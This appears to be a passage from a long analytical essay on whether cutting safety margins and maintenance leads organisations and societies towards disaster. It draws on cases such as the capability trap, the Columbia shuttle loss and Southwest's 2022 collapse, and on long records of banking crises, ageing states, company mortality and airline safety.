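Output is the number of hours people work multiplied by what they produce per hour. Productivity declines unless people also spend time on maintenance, training and improvement. When output falls short of the target, managers can close the gap at once by pressing people to work more (the *work harder* loop), or over months or years by having them improve the process (*work smarter*). Once people cannot work longer hours, they find time by skipping maintenance and training (*shortcuts*), and output rises because machines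 take time to deteriorate. The *reinvestment* loop strengthens whichever trend is already under way. Reliable machines leave people time for maintenance, which makes the machines more reliable, while repairs to neglected machines take up that time.

Suppose a worker spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week on production and 10 on maintenance and training. The worker makes 10 units per hour of production, or 300 a week. Each month, productivity falls by 5% but also gains 0.05 units an hour for every weekly hour of maintenance and training. With 10 such hours, the gain equals the loss. The worker then changes the split permanently.

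| Months after the change | Weekly output with maintenance and training cut to 4 hours | Weekly output with maintenance and training raised to 15 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 250 |
| 3 | 329 | 268 |
| 6 | 303 | 283 |
| 12 | 261 | 307 |
| 24 | 207 | 339 |
| In the long run | 144 | 375 |

The cut raises output for six months and lowers it after that. Total output over the first year is still about 3% higher, so a manager who changes jobs after a year leaves with a good record. A manager who stays may react to the decline by cutting the last four hours as well. At twelve months, that would raise output from 261 to 290 units, but output would then fall faster than before.

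Managers often see the output but not what workers gave up to produce it. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, managers press each worker for six more productive hours a week. Workers find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and improvement work. The managers see all six, conclude that people had been slacking, and overestimate the effect of pressure threefold. When output drops months later, they blame the workers again. Firms also tend to promote people who rescue late projects over people whose projects were never late.

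The best evidence comes from the chemicals company Du Pont. In 1991 it found that it spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the best firms in its industry, yet its plants ran 10% to 15% less. A team there built a game that let players experience the effects of two maintenance policies within hours. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had adopted the team's programme by the end of 1993, and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants without it. The plants that took part may have had better managers to begin with, but most accident research has no comparison group.

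BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, had fallen into the trap after cutting costs in the 1980s. When it introduced the same methods in 1994, its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months. Later, the average time between pump failures increased from 12 months to 58, and in 1998 another company bought the refinery, which kept it from closing. One team spent $5,000 to stop burning off butane worth $1.5 million a year, which members of the team had known how to do for eight years.

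These recoveries count against the inevitability claim, because the correction was affordable and the better-maintained plants also performed better. They support the tendency claim, since Repenning and Sterman think few organisations escape the trap. But the idea is easy to apply too widely. *The Capability Trap* extends it to the 2007 collapse of the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis, which the US National Transportation Safety Board traced to steel plates that the designers had made too thin in the 1960s. Neglected maintenance is easy to find after a bridge falls, even when it didn't cause the collapse.

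### Columbia: savings, warnings and foam

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, and all seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch, according to Spaceflight Now. *Columbia* ran into it at about 545 miles an hour, according to *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, and the impact opened a hole in the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

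After the Cold War, NASA could no longer get bigger budgets, but it kept its ambitions and tried to achieve them for less money. The shuttle budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. The shuttle workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. Operating costs fell by 21% between 1991 and 1994, which an outside review attributed mainly to better organisation. By one estimate, a contract that put much of the work under one company saved more than $1 billion in six years, although its supporters had predicted $500 million to $1 billion every year.

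Other savings only postponed spending. NASA had to hang nets inside its main assembly building to keep pieces of the concrete ceiling from hitting the shuttle. Rain washed zinc off parts of the launch pad and onto the shuttle's wings, where it made pinholes in the protective panels.

NASA had plenty of warnings. In 1989 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, calculated that if each flight had a 98% chance of success, there was an even chance of losing a shuttle within 34 flights. A committee under the aerospace executive Norman Augustine wrote in 1990 that another loss was likely within several years. In 1995 other advisers called the shuttle mature enough to need much less oversight, and NASA's safety panel accused them of complacency. José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton that year to defend having two teams of engineers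 check each other's work. After two close calls in 1999, a review team found that the desire to cut costs was weakening risk management. It also warned NASA against accepting a risk just because earlier flights had gone well.

NASA acted on some of this. In 2000 it stopped cutting staff and announced that it would hire several hundred people. But rising operating costs led it to shrink a five-year plan for shuttle upgrades from $1.84 billion to $1.22 billion. It also asked the White House budget office for $600 million to repair its buildings and got nothing.

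None of these warnings was about foam. The shuttle's external tank had shed foam since the first flight in 1981, although the design rules did not allow it. Because shuttles kept coming home, NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance matter. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had described the same process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the loss of Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. Hot gas had escaped past a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had seen damage to such seals on earlier flights, and each time they analysed it and judged it acceptable. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*, in which people gradually accept a departure from the design as normal because nothing bad has come of it. In her account, the people involved mostly followed the rules and did not knowingly gamble with lives.

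A run of successful flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 87 missions between the two accidents. If every flight had a 2% chance of disaster, there would still be a 17% chance of 87 successes in a row, and a 42% chance if the risk were 1%. Two losses in 113 flights give a reliability of about 98%, the figure in the 1989 calculation. Yet a senior NASA official told Congress in September 2001 that the risk had fallen by more than a factor of five.

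The *Columbia* accident only partly meets the first of the four conditions, that the gain was real. Its direct cause does not meet the second, that the gain required changes of this kind. NASA had tolerated foam damage for years before it started cutting costs in 1991, so the habit did not come from the savings. Schedule pressure may have made the habit worse. NASA had promised to deliver a section of the space station by a fixed date, a requirement the board called artificial. In PBS's *Columbia Report Background*, the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, said that the programme had come to emphasise cost and schedule.

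It is less clear than the board's account suggests that the cuts raised the hazard rate. NASA lost one shuttle in its first 25 flights, before the cuts, and one in the next 88. Two accidents are too few to show whether the rate rose or fell. The 1999 review team's judgement that safety was eroding is better evidence, because the team reached it before the second accident.

NASA had a chance to correct its mistake before Columbia was lost. During the flight, engineers who had seen the foam strike on film wanted military images of the wing, but managers did not get them. The board later judged that if NASA had known about the hole early enough, it might have been able to send another shuttle to rescue the crew, though with considerable difficulty. According to Universe Today's *Columbia Accident Report Released*, the board did not consider the shuttle inherently unsafe, but thought NASA's management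 was unfit to run it safely beyond the short term.

The political scientist in the argument over Alfvén's maintenance bill would point to what happened after *Challenger*. NASA accepted many reforms, but by 2003 its old habits had returned, including schedule pressure and a safety staff that stayed silent. Graham Warwick reported for Flightglobal that the board made 29 recommendations and doubted that renewed vigilance alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. This is good evidence that organisations can undo a correction, though not that they always will. After 2003, NASA redesigned the part of the tank that had shed the foam, began inspecting the wings in orbit, and flew 22 more missions without losing a crew. It would have had a 64% chance of doing so even if the risk had stayed at 2% per flight.

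### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

The collapse of Southwest's schedule at Christmas 2022 allows a better comparison, because other airlines faced the same storm. Severe winter weather reached Denver and Chicago, two of Southwest's largest bases, a few days before Christmas. Every major US airline cancelled flights, and most recovered within days, but Southwest was still cancelling most of its schedule after the weather had improved. Southwest cancelled 16,900 flights and stranded more than two million passengers, according to the US Department of Transportation.

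Southwest made a profit every year from 1973 to 2019, partly because its planes spent little time on the ground. Many of its planes and crews travel from city to city instead of returning to a central hub, so a flight may have to wait for a plane, pilots and cabin crew coming from different places. More dependencies require more spare time, as with the critical buffer in the railway model.

Southwest used a program called SkySolver to reassign crews after disruptions. Andrew Watterson, the airline's chief operating officer, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the number of late cancellations had overwhelmed it. Schedulers then had to match crews to flights by hand, and some crews spent hours on the phone trying to report where they were. Southwest recovered by flying only about a third of its schedule for several days while it moved crews and planes back into position.

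The pilots' union told the same committee that it had warned managers about crew scheduling for years. In an earlier breakdown, in October 2021, the airline had cancelled about 2,000 flights over a long weekend. Southwest could easily afford the remedies, and within months of the later disruption it had updated the program and ordered more de-icing equipment. The disruption reduced its profits by roughly $1 billion, and in December 2023 the department imposed a penalty of $140 million, most of it to compensate future passengers.

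The official findings are narrower than those on *Columbia*. The department found that Southwest had broken its duties to customers, for example by leaving them unable to reach anyone by phone and by paying refunds late. It did not publish an engineering investigation of the crew system, so the technical explanation comes mostly from the airline and its unions, who disagreed about who was to blame.

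Southwest's gain was real, but the comparison with other airlines suggests that its network was more fragile, although it also had more flights in the cities with the worst weather. Southwest could afford the correction, which counts against any claim that the collapse was inevitable. The collapse also wasn't a disaster in the strict sense, because the airline was running normally again by the end of the month.

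### Margins removed to improve the figures

Frank Schweitzer, who studies complex systems at ETH Zurich, argues in *Resilience* (2026) that organisations often take resources away from resilience to improve their performance, until a shock brings them down and they have to rebuild. His example is the German railway company Deutsche Bahn. He writes that it reduced safety margins and backup arrangements to make its performance figures look better before a planned sale of shares, and that the figures improved but the system later collapsed.

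He gives no data or sources for the railway's decline, so it only illustrates his argument. He also draws a curve in which performance keeps rising while resilience falls, which he calls a mockup. The measurements come from an open-source software project over ten years. As the project grew, one person came to coordinate most of the work. Every measure of productivity rose, but the network of contributors became less robust because so much depended on that person. After internal conflicts led to the coordinator's removal, productivity fell. The project then reorganised, and productivity settled below its peak.

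One project can show that productivity may rise while robustness falls, but not that this is common. Schweitzer mentions a large study that tested the trade-off but gives no figures from it. He does explain why managers might give up resilience. In interviews, they called this rational because their pay depended on performance, and organisations have no accepted measure of resilience to reward instead. Both the project and the railway survived, though he cites estimates that rebuilding the railway's resilience could take more than a decade.

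### Are some accidents inevitable?

Somebody could have acted differently in each of these cases, but the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that for some technologies this hardly matters. He had studied the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where several small faults combined in a way the operators could not understand at the time.

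Perrow identified two dangerous properties of systems. A system has *complex interactions* if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. It is *tightly coupled* if one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people cannot stop a fault from spreading. He thought that in a system with both properties, some combination of small faults would eventually get past every protection. He called the result a *normal accident* because it follows from the way the system works, even if it rarely happens.

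More safety equipment may not help, because every alarm and backup adds new interactions. Perrow also saw a conflict over who should be in charge. When interactions are complex, people on the spot need to use their judgement, but tight coupling requires everyone to follow central orders without delay. He doubted that any organisation could do both.

A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts spent time on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control centres and at a nuclear power plant, studying organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious accidents. The group called these *high-reliability organisations*. On a carrier, officers normally give the orders, but when planes are landing in quick succession, authority shifts to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. These organisations also train constantly, have people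 check one another's work, and reward those who report their own mistakes. All of this takes time and staff that a cost-cutter might consider wasteful. NASA began comparing its own practices with those of the US Navy's nuclear submarine programme in 2002, shortly before it lost *Columbia*.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear weapons because they looked like the best case for the optimists. The military had money, discipline and an overwhelming reason to be careful, and no accident had ever caused a nuclear explosion. But Sagan found a long series of close calls in the records. One night during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the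 wrong alarm sound. Pilots there believed that war had begun and ran to fighters that carried nuclear weapons, but an officer stopped them on the runway.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this record better, because the safety system had produced the danger. He also found that military organisations often hid such incidents or treated them as proof that their protections worked. A defender of high reliability can reply that the protections did work. The absence of an accidental nuclear war doesn't show who is right, because the chance of getting through 45 years without one was 96% if the risk was 0.1% a year, and still 64% if it was 1% a year.

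Critics, including La Porte, objected that Perrow's theory cannot be refuted. If a complex, tightly coupled system has had no accident, the theory's supporters can say that not enough time has passed, and after an accident in any system they can describe that system as complex and tightly coupled. The rival theory has a similar weakness when researchers stop calling an organisation highly reliable after it has an accident. Researchers could test both theories by rating many systems for complexity and coupling in advance, then counting accidents per year of operation. Commercial aviation would be a difficult case for Perrow's theory because its accident rate has fallen for decades.

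Even if Perrow is right, his theory supports only part of the inevitability claim. It concerns a system's design, whether or not people changed it to improve performance. Removing slack does, however, make a system more tightly coupled. Perrow also thought that giving up the technology would always work as a correction. He recommended this for nuclear weapons and nuclear power because he judged their likely harm greater than any reasonable benefit.

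### The organisations that nobody investigates

Knowing the outcome of an event makes people think it was more likely all along. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this *hindsight bias* in 1975 by having people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them how it had ended, giving different groups different endings. People rated the ending they had been given as more likely than did readers who had been told no ending, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The bias affects investigators too. The Augustine committee's warning of 1990 looks prophetic now, but NASA then flew for twelve years without losing a shuttle, and an official who ignored the warning would have seemed right throughout.

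Hindsight also makes it easy to find someone to blame. Rasmussen pointed out that people hardly ever follow rules to the letter, since doing so would bring most work to a halt, and that some civil servants strike by doing exactly this. Investigators can therefore nearly always find a broken rule after an accident, but they would also find broken rules on ordinary days if they looked.

The same problem arises with whole organisations. Suppose 90% of the firms in an industry have cut maintenance, and the cuts have no effect on safety. About 90% of the firms that have accidents will then have cut maintenance. Someone who reads only accident reports would find cuts in nearly all of them and might reasonably, but wrongly, blame the cuts. To measure the effect of the cuts, a researcher has to know how many firms made them without having an accident, and how many had an accident without making them.

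Very few of the studies here come close to this. The Du Pont plants have a comparison group, though not a random one, and Southwest's competitors faced the same storm with different networks. There was only one shuttle programme, so the nearest substitute is what people recorded before they knew the outcome. Close calls can also help, since they are much more common than disasters and include cases where the protections held. But researchers can use them only if organisations keep honest records, and Sagan found that organisations often had reasons not to keep them.

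## Long records of banks, states and airlines

Researchers have long lists of banks, states, listed companies and airlines, including those that survived. These lists test the tendency claim more fairly than accident reports do, but they contain much less detail and often give the date of a failure without a reliable cause.

### How calm could make banks fragile

The American economist Hyman Minsky argued that a long calm makes a financial system fragile. He sorted borrowers into three types by how they can repay. Suppose three firms each borrow $1 million at 5% interest. A firm with $130,000 a year to spare can pay the interest and clear the debt in ten years (*hedge finance*). A firm with $60,000 can pay the interest but needs a new loan when the old one falls due (*speculative finance*). A firm with $40,000 cannot pay the interest, so it has to borrow more or sell what it bought for more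 than it paid (*Ponzi finance*, named after a swindler who paid early investors with later investors' money).

Just after a crisis, lenders accept little except hedge finance. Over several years with few defaults, firms that borrowed heavily earn more than cautious ones, and banks that refused to lend to them lose business. Lenders relax their standards, and speculative and Ponzi borrowers owe a growing share of the debt. A modest shock is then enough to cause trouble. If interest rates rise from 5% to 7%, the firm with $60,000 can no longer pay its interest. If many such firms sell property at the same time, prices fall and ruin the Ponzi borrowers as well.

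In this account, people partly forget how bad things can get. In 2014 the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov published a model in which nobody forgets. Banks and other specialists use capital more productively than households do, and they buy it partly with borrowed money. After losses, they have to sell some of it to households, who value it less, so the price falls and the specialists lose more. When shocks from outside become smaller, the specialists borrow more and keep less of their own money in reserve. The danger from forced sales remains and can even grow, which Brunnermeier and Sannikov called the *volatility paradox*.

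A rough calculation shows how calmer conditions can lead to a larger crash. Suppose banks hold $10 of assets for every $1 of their own money and want to keep that ratio. If asset prices fall by 1%, they have to sell about 9% of their assets. If every 1% they sell pushes prices down by another 0.04%, which forces further sales, prices end up falling by about 1.6% in total. Suppose outside shocks then become half as large, and the banks feel safe enough to hold $20 of assets for every $1 of their own. They now have to sell 19% of their assets for every 1% fall in prices, so a shock of 0.5% grows into a fall of 2.1%.

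The banks' owners gain from borrowing more until the crash. If the assets earn 5% and borrowing costs 4%, the owners earn 14% a year on their money at the lower level of borrowing and 24% at the higher. The shrinking safety margin is a result of Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, whereas it was only an assumption in the models of railways and supply chains. Each bank also ignores the losses that its asset sales cause other banks, just as firms with low inventories ignore the harm that shortages do to their customers.

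### Testing the idea on two centuries of crises

Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested whether calm tends to come before banking crises. They collected share prices from 60 countries, starting in 1800 for Britain and the United States and ending in 2010, and used a list of 259 banking crises. They measured volatility by how widely monthly returns varied within a year, and compared it with the country's long-run trend, calculated only from earlier years so that later events could not affect the predictions.

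Danielsson and colleagues found that unusually low volatility predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not, after allowing for inflation, public debt, income and political institutions. When volatility over the previous five years was one percentage point further below its trend, the chance of a crisis was about one percentage point higher. That is a large effect, because a typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a banking crisis only once in 37 years, or in about 2.7% of years. The effect was smaller when they measured volatility over one year (0.64 points) or ten (0.84). They suggest that people need a few years of calm to change their expectations, but stop seeing calm as an opportunity to take more risk when it has lasted a very long time.

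Low volatility is a useful but far from certain warning of a crisis. Given two randomly chosen years, one in which a crisis began and one in which none did, someone who judged by low volatility alone would pick the crisis year about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Evidence also supports the steps between calm and crisis. In 37 countries with data from the 1960s onwards, unusually heavy lending followed long periods of low volatility. In 31 countries with data from the 1980s, banks and other financial firms had more assets for each dollar of their own money after such periods, even when the growth of lending was taken into account. These findings support Minsky's argument better than a link between calm and crisis alone would. Low interest rates could cause both the calm and the borrowing, but the result held when Danielsson and colleagues accounted for them.

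The effect was absent between 1800 and 1913, when stock markets were small and most banks were partnerships whose owners had more to lose. It was also absent in 24 rich countries between 1967 and 2006, with either of two lists of crises. The same countries did show the effect over the full two centuries, so the shorter period may contain too few crises.

### Booms that ended without a crisis

Fast borrowing is a more direct warning sign than calm. In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) studied 42 countries between 1950 and 2016, which had 50 crises among them. They looked for years in which debt had grown faster over the previous three years than in 80% of cases, while share or house prices had risen faster than in two thirds of cases.

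| Type of boom | Years of boom, all countries | Crisis within three years | No crisis within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business debt and share prices | 75 | 34 (45%) | 41 (55%) |
| Household debt and house prices | 114 | 42 (37%) | 72 (63%) |
| At least one of these | 170 | 61 (36%) | 109 (64%) |
| Both at once | 19 | 15 (79%) | 4 (21%) |

In normal times, when neither debt nor prices had grown unusually fast, the chance of a crisis within three years was about 7%. A boom made a crisis several times more likely, but nearly two thirds of boom years were not followed by a crisis within three years. The table counts years, so a three-year boom appears three times. Of the 50 crises, 18 had no boom of either type in the three years before.

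Someone who watched only economic growth would have missed the danger. In the year after a boom in business debt and share prices, economies grew by an average of 4.2%, the same as after a year with middling growth in both. No country in the data had a severe contraction (a fall in output of at least 2%) that year, but 40% had one within four years. This is close to a hidden trajectory, but warning signs first appeared in the debt and share price figures about three years before the crisis on average.

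It is harder to judge whether the gain required the danger. After booms that led to no crisis, growth over the next three years was close to normal. Total growth over those years was 1.3 percentage points higher than normal after business booms and 0.9 points lower after household booms, and either difference could easily be due to chance. If heavy borrowing had paid for unusually good investments, growth after these harmless booms should have been higher. But the comparison leaves out growth during the boom itself, which may be what bankers and politicians care about most.

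Danielsson and colleagues found no banking crises between 1949 and 1972, when governments regulated finance tightly and restricted the movement of money between countries. Many rich economies grew quickly in those years, but some of that growth was recovery from the war, so the strict rules may still have slowed growth. The period shows that economies can perform well for a quarter of a century without frequent banking crises, and that calm need not lead to a crisis while the rules against heavy borrowing hold.

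Governments had the technical means to correct the later booms too. A central bank can raise interest rates, and a regulator can make banks hold more capital or limit the size of mortgages. Greenwood and colleagues estimate that the chance of a crisis in the United States within three years rose from 31% in 2002 to 51% in 2006. Their results are similar but somewhat weaker when they define booms using only figures available at the time. They conclude that governments should act on such warnings unless false alarms are extremely expensive. But Hank Paulson, Tim Geithner and Ben Bernanke, the three officials who led the American response in 2008, all considered such crises largely unpredictable. Restraining lending also annoys borrowers immediately, and if it prevents a crisis, nobody can show that it did.

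A crisis can also make people more careful, which lowers the risk of another, while leaving their banks too weak for the next shock. Danielsson and colleagues found that countries with a crisis in the past five years were less likely to have another, which fits Nye's argument that frightened people make corrections. But Greenwood and colleagues looked at nine crises that came without even a mild boom beforehand, and seven of them followed soon after an earlier crisis.

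This is the best support so far for the tendency claim, since the data include the countries where nothing went wrong. It supports a tendency towards repeated crises, but a banking crisis can be very expensive without being a disaster in the strict sense, because countries recover and repair their banks.

### States that become weaker with age

A credit boom builds over a few years, but Tainter thought old empires weakened over centuries. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University and colleagues looked for such a decline using methods for studying human lifespans. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) describes their data as covering 324 premodern states over five millennia, but the website Resilience gives a shorter period, 2000 BC to AD 1800.

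The chance that a state would end rose steeply for about two centuries after it was founded and then levelled off. An earlier study of about forty ancient empires found that the chance did not depend on age, but with so few empires a moderate rise would be easy to miss.

The levelling off greatly affects how long states can last. If the hazard rate rises steadily from 0.1% to 0.5% a year over the first 200 years and then stays there, about 55% of states reach the age of 200, and about one of 324 states reaches 1,200. If the hazard rate kept rising at the same pace, the chance that any of the 324 would reach 1,200 would be less than one in ten thousand. *The vulnerability of aging states* also says that the levelling off allows some states to persist for millennia.

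Individual states may keep ageing after 200 years. Suppose half of all states are weak, with a constant hazard of 1% a year, and the other half are strong, with 0.2%. The average starts at 0.6%. After 200 years most of the weak states have gone, and the average among the survivors has fallen to 0.33%, although no state has become safer. This sorting happens in any mixed group, and it could hide continued ageing among the survivors. It also makes the early rise more impressive, because the hazard rose while the weakest states were dropping out.

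Missing records could also explain the early rise. States that lasted only a few years leave fewer inscriptions and chronicles, so historians are more likely to miss them. Suppose the true hazard is 0.5% a year at every age, but 60% of the states that ended within fifty years have left no trace. The surviving records would then give a hazard of only about 0.2% for those fifty years and 0.5% afterwards, which looks like ageing. A second dataset, Seshat, has 291 political units, but it would also lack any state that left no records.

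Even for well-known states, it is often unclear when they began and ended. Western Rome might have ended in 476, when its last emperor lost his throne, or decades earlier, when it lost control of most of its provinces. CSER, a research centre at Cambridge, describes several versions of the data. The strictest counts a state as ended if it lost its independence for more than 25 years, and other versions use dates from Wikipedia and Encyclopaedia Britannica. CSER planned to have experts check the dates and to record whether each state collapsed, changed into something else, fell to a conqueror or passed to a new dynasty. The type of ending matters here because a state may end without any disaster, for example if one royal family replaces another and the farmers go on planting.

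Scheffer and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the rise, including damage to the environment, growing complexity, growing inequality, and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. Some of these could be side effects of success. A state that clears more forest for farming feeds more people until the soil washes away. But researchers cannot tell from the lifespans of states which process was at work, or whether a particular state had become richer by weakening itself. The archaeologist Tim Kohler, a co-author, told Washington State University that droughts and other catastrophes are often only triggers, and that their effect depends on conditions inside a society. Alfvén's survivors thought the same. To confirm this, researchers would have to show that similar droughts brought down old states more often than young ones, or that old states recovered from them more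 slowly.

### Populations with more setbacks

If calm makes banks careless, regular trouble might keep a society strong. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in prehistory in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*. They used radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites in 16 regions, covering 30,000 years. A century with many dated hearths and bones probably had more people than a century with few. They found 154 downturns, periods when the number of dates fell well below the expected trend, and half of these lasted longer than 98 years.

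For each downturn, they measured *resistance*, meaning how little the population fell, and the rate of recovery. If b is the population at the start, x its lowest point and e its level at the end, the two measures are

resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)

recovery = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

A population that falls from 100 to 50 and ends the downturn at 90 scores 0.33 for resistance and 0.67 for recovery. A recovery score of 1 means the population returned to its starting level. The median recovery score was 0.64, and 86% of downturns ended before the population had returned to its starting level.

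Riris and colleagues found that populations with more frequent downturns fell less in each one and recovered better afterwards. Downturns ranged from about 0.6 per thousand years in Korea to 2.4 in the Cape region of South Africa. Their frequency accounted for much of the difference in how far populations fell and less of the difference in how well they recovered. The researchers think that repeated exposure led people to adapt, though the dates cannot show how. People might have stored more grain after a famine, for instance, or kept up ties with neighbours who could take them in.

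Farming supports more people on the same land, but farmers and herders had downturns more often than populations that lived mainly from the sea or from a mixture of foods. In this account, the downturns then made the population more resilient, which is nearly the opposite of what Alfvén's survivors feared. Riris and colleagues also mention the Norse settlers in Greenland, whose case fits that fear better. The settlers turned to a narrow diet of seafood, which protected them from bad harvests but left them more exposed to the long cooling of the North Atlantic.

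Part of the pattern could come from the measurements. Archaeologists can detect small dips in a region with thousands of radiocarbon dates that they would miss in a region with a few hundred. The region with more dates would seem to have more downturns, and milder ones, even if its people were no tougher. A population that has just lost most of its people also cannot suffer another large loss for some time, so very deep downturns must be rare. Riris and colleagues also left out studies that reported no significant downturns. A population that stayed steady for thousands of years would be the most useful comparison, because it would show whether a long calm leaves people unprepared.

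The result is compatible with the finding that states age, because a population can survive the fall of its government. If both findings are right, people may learn from setbacks while their states grow more rigid.

### Companies that do not age

Listed companies compete every day, so if competition steadily made organisations more fragile, old companies should fail more often than young ones. Madeleine Daepp, Luís Bettencourt and two colleagues tested this in *The mortality of companies* (2015), using data on more than 25,000 listed North American companies from 1950 to 2009. They found that a company's chance of disappearing was roughly the same at every age. In every industry, about half of the companies disappeared within ten years, a hazard rate of 6.7% a year. At that rate, 3% of companies last fifty years and one in a thousand lasts a century.

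This is some evidence against the idea that few firms escape the capability trap, in which cuts to maintenance slowly reduce output. If most firms sank further into the trap every year, their risk of disappearing should rise with age. It may stay level because firms repair the damage, or because experience makes up for it. But the sorting that could hide ageing among states could also hide it among companies. Companies also often disappear through mergers, and a firm that a rival buys at a high price has not failed in any ordinary sense.

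Competition may do harm even if the hazard rate is the same at every age. A rate of 6.7% a year is very high, and competition may cause much of it. Firms would then be about as fragile when new as when old. To find out, researchers would have to compare firms of the same age under strong and weak competition.

### Airlines that became cheaper and safer

Airlines have cut costs for decades in a business where mistakes can kill hundreds of people. After the United States stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978, and other countries followed, airlines lowered fares, filled more seats and kept planes in the air longer each day. New cockpits let two pilots do work that had once also needed a flight engineer. If such changes generally led to disaster, flying should have become more dangerous.

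Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Jan Reig Torra calculated the risk of death for passengers on scheduled flights worldwide in a 2024 paper, *Airline safety: Still getting better?*

| Period | Passenger boardings for each death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
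| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk of death per boarding fell by about 7% a year, and by 2018–2022 it was about one thirty-ninth of what it had been half a century earlier. The International Air Transport Association counted 244 deaths on board in 2024, among about 40 million flights. In 2025, more than 300 people on airliners died in two accidents alone, when an Air India jet crashed in Ahmedabad and a regional jet collided with an army helicopter near Washington. That was a bad year, but it isn't clear evidence that the trend has turned, because about 5 billion boardings a year at the 2018–2022 rate would lead to about 365 deaths.

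If the risk kept falling at this pace, someone who took ten flights a year forever, starting at the 2018–2022 level of risk, would have about a 1 in 96,000 chance of dying in a crash. If the risk stopped falling, that person would eventually be certain to die in one, but after an average of more than a million years.

Airlines are a strong counterexample to the broadest form of the tendency claim, probably in part because they cannot undercut their rivals by giving up certain safety margins. Every jet has to carry reserve fuel and be able to fly after losing an engine, and regulators limit pilots' working hours. Investigators also publish what they find after a crash, so every airline can learn from it, and pilots in many countries can report close calls with little fear of punishment. The margins that keep flights on schedule are much less protected, and Southwest's schedule collapsed in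 2022.

The average can hide a bad decision. Two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed in 2018 and 2019 because of a flaw in a new control system, killing 346 people during the safest period in the table. Regulators then grounded the whole fleet until Boeing had fixed the flaw. They could do this because other planes were available in the meantime. A society that depends on a single system, like Alfvén's, cannot shut it down while engineers look for the fault.

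### What these hazard rates can settle

The possibility claim requires only one bank that borrowed more, earned more and then failed because of its borrowing, even if the failure rate for banks in general is falling.

Whether the hazard rises or falls over time matters for the tendency claim only if something connects it to the changes. The hazard for states rises with age, but nobody has shown that modifications made to improve performance are the reason. The banking data are better evidence of a connection because calm, borrowing and crisis follow one another in the expected order. For companies the hazard is level, and for air passengers it has fallen a long way. Together these records suggest that only some systems drift towards danger, and that rules and feedback strongly influence which ones do.

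A rising hazard is not enough to show that disaster is inevitable. Airlines are evidence against inevitability, because they kept the hazard down while carrying more passengers at lower fares. A supporter of the claim can reply that an airline is not like a society, because there are thousands of planes, each crash destroys only one or two of them, and the rest of the industry learns from it. This is a serious reply, but it changes the claim to one about the danger of having only one copy of something essential. A society could in principle avoid that danger by keeping several copies.

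Records of this kind are also less reliable for judging the risk of rare, very large failures. A long run without one is weak evidence of safety, as it was for the space shuttle. Someone who studied banks only from 1949 to 1972 might have concluded that rich countries had ended banking crises.

The size of the failures makes this worse. If accidents ten times as deadly are only five times as rare, each tenfold step up in size adds, on average, twice as many deaths as the step below it. Most of the expected deaths then come from accidents too rare to have happened yet. In aviation, the number of people on board limits the death toll. The worst accident on record, a collision between two jumbo jets on Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people, so fifty years of flights give a fairly complete picture of how deadly crashes can be. Wars, epidemics and failures of a whole power grid have no such low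 limit.

A good record can improve while the danger grows. Suppose a country has 20 small accidents a year that kill 10 people each, and a 0.5% chance each year of a catastrophe that would kill 100,000. The average is 700 deaths a year, of which 500 come from the catastrophe. A new safety system halves the number of small accidents but doubles the chance of the catastrophe, so the average rises to 1,100 deaths a year. Yet there is about a 60% chance that the next fifty years will pass without the catastrophe, and throughout that time the official figures will show half as many deaths as before.

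## Whether preventing small fires, floods and blackouts causes large ones

Fire crews put out small fires, levees hold back small floods, and grid engineers prevent small power cuts. Critics argue that each of these protections makes a larger disaster more likely, like the imaginary safety system that halved small accidents and doubled the chance of a catastrophe. Researchers can test this argument unusually well in these cases because they can measure both the benefit of the protection and the danger that may build up, such as dead wood, houses on a floodplain or heavily loaded power lines.

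### Fires that nobody allows to burn

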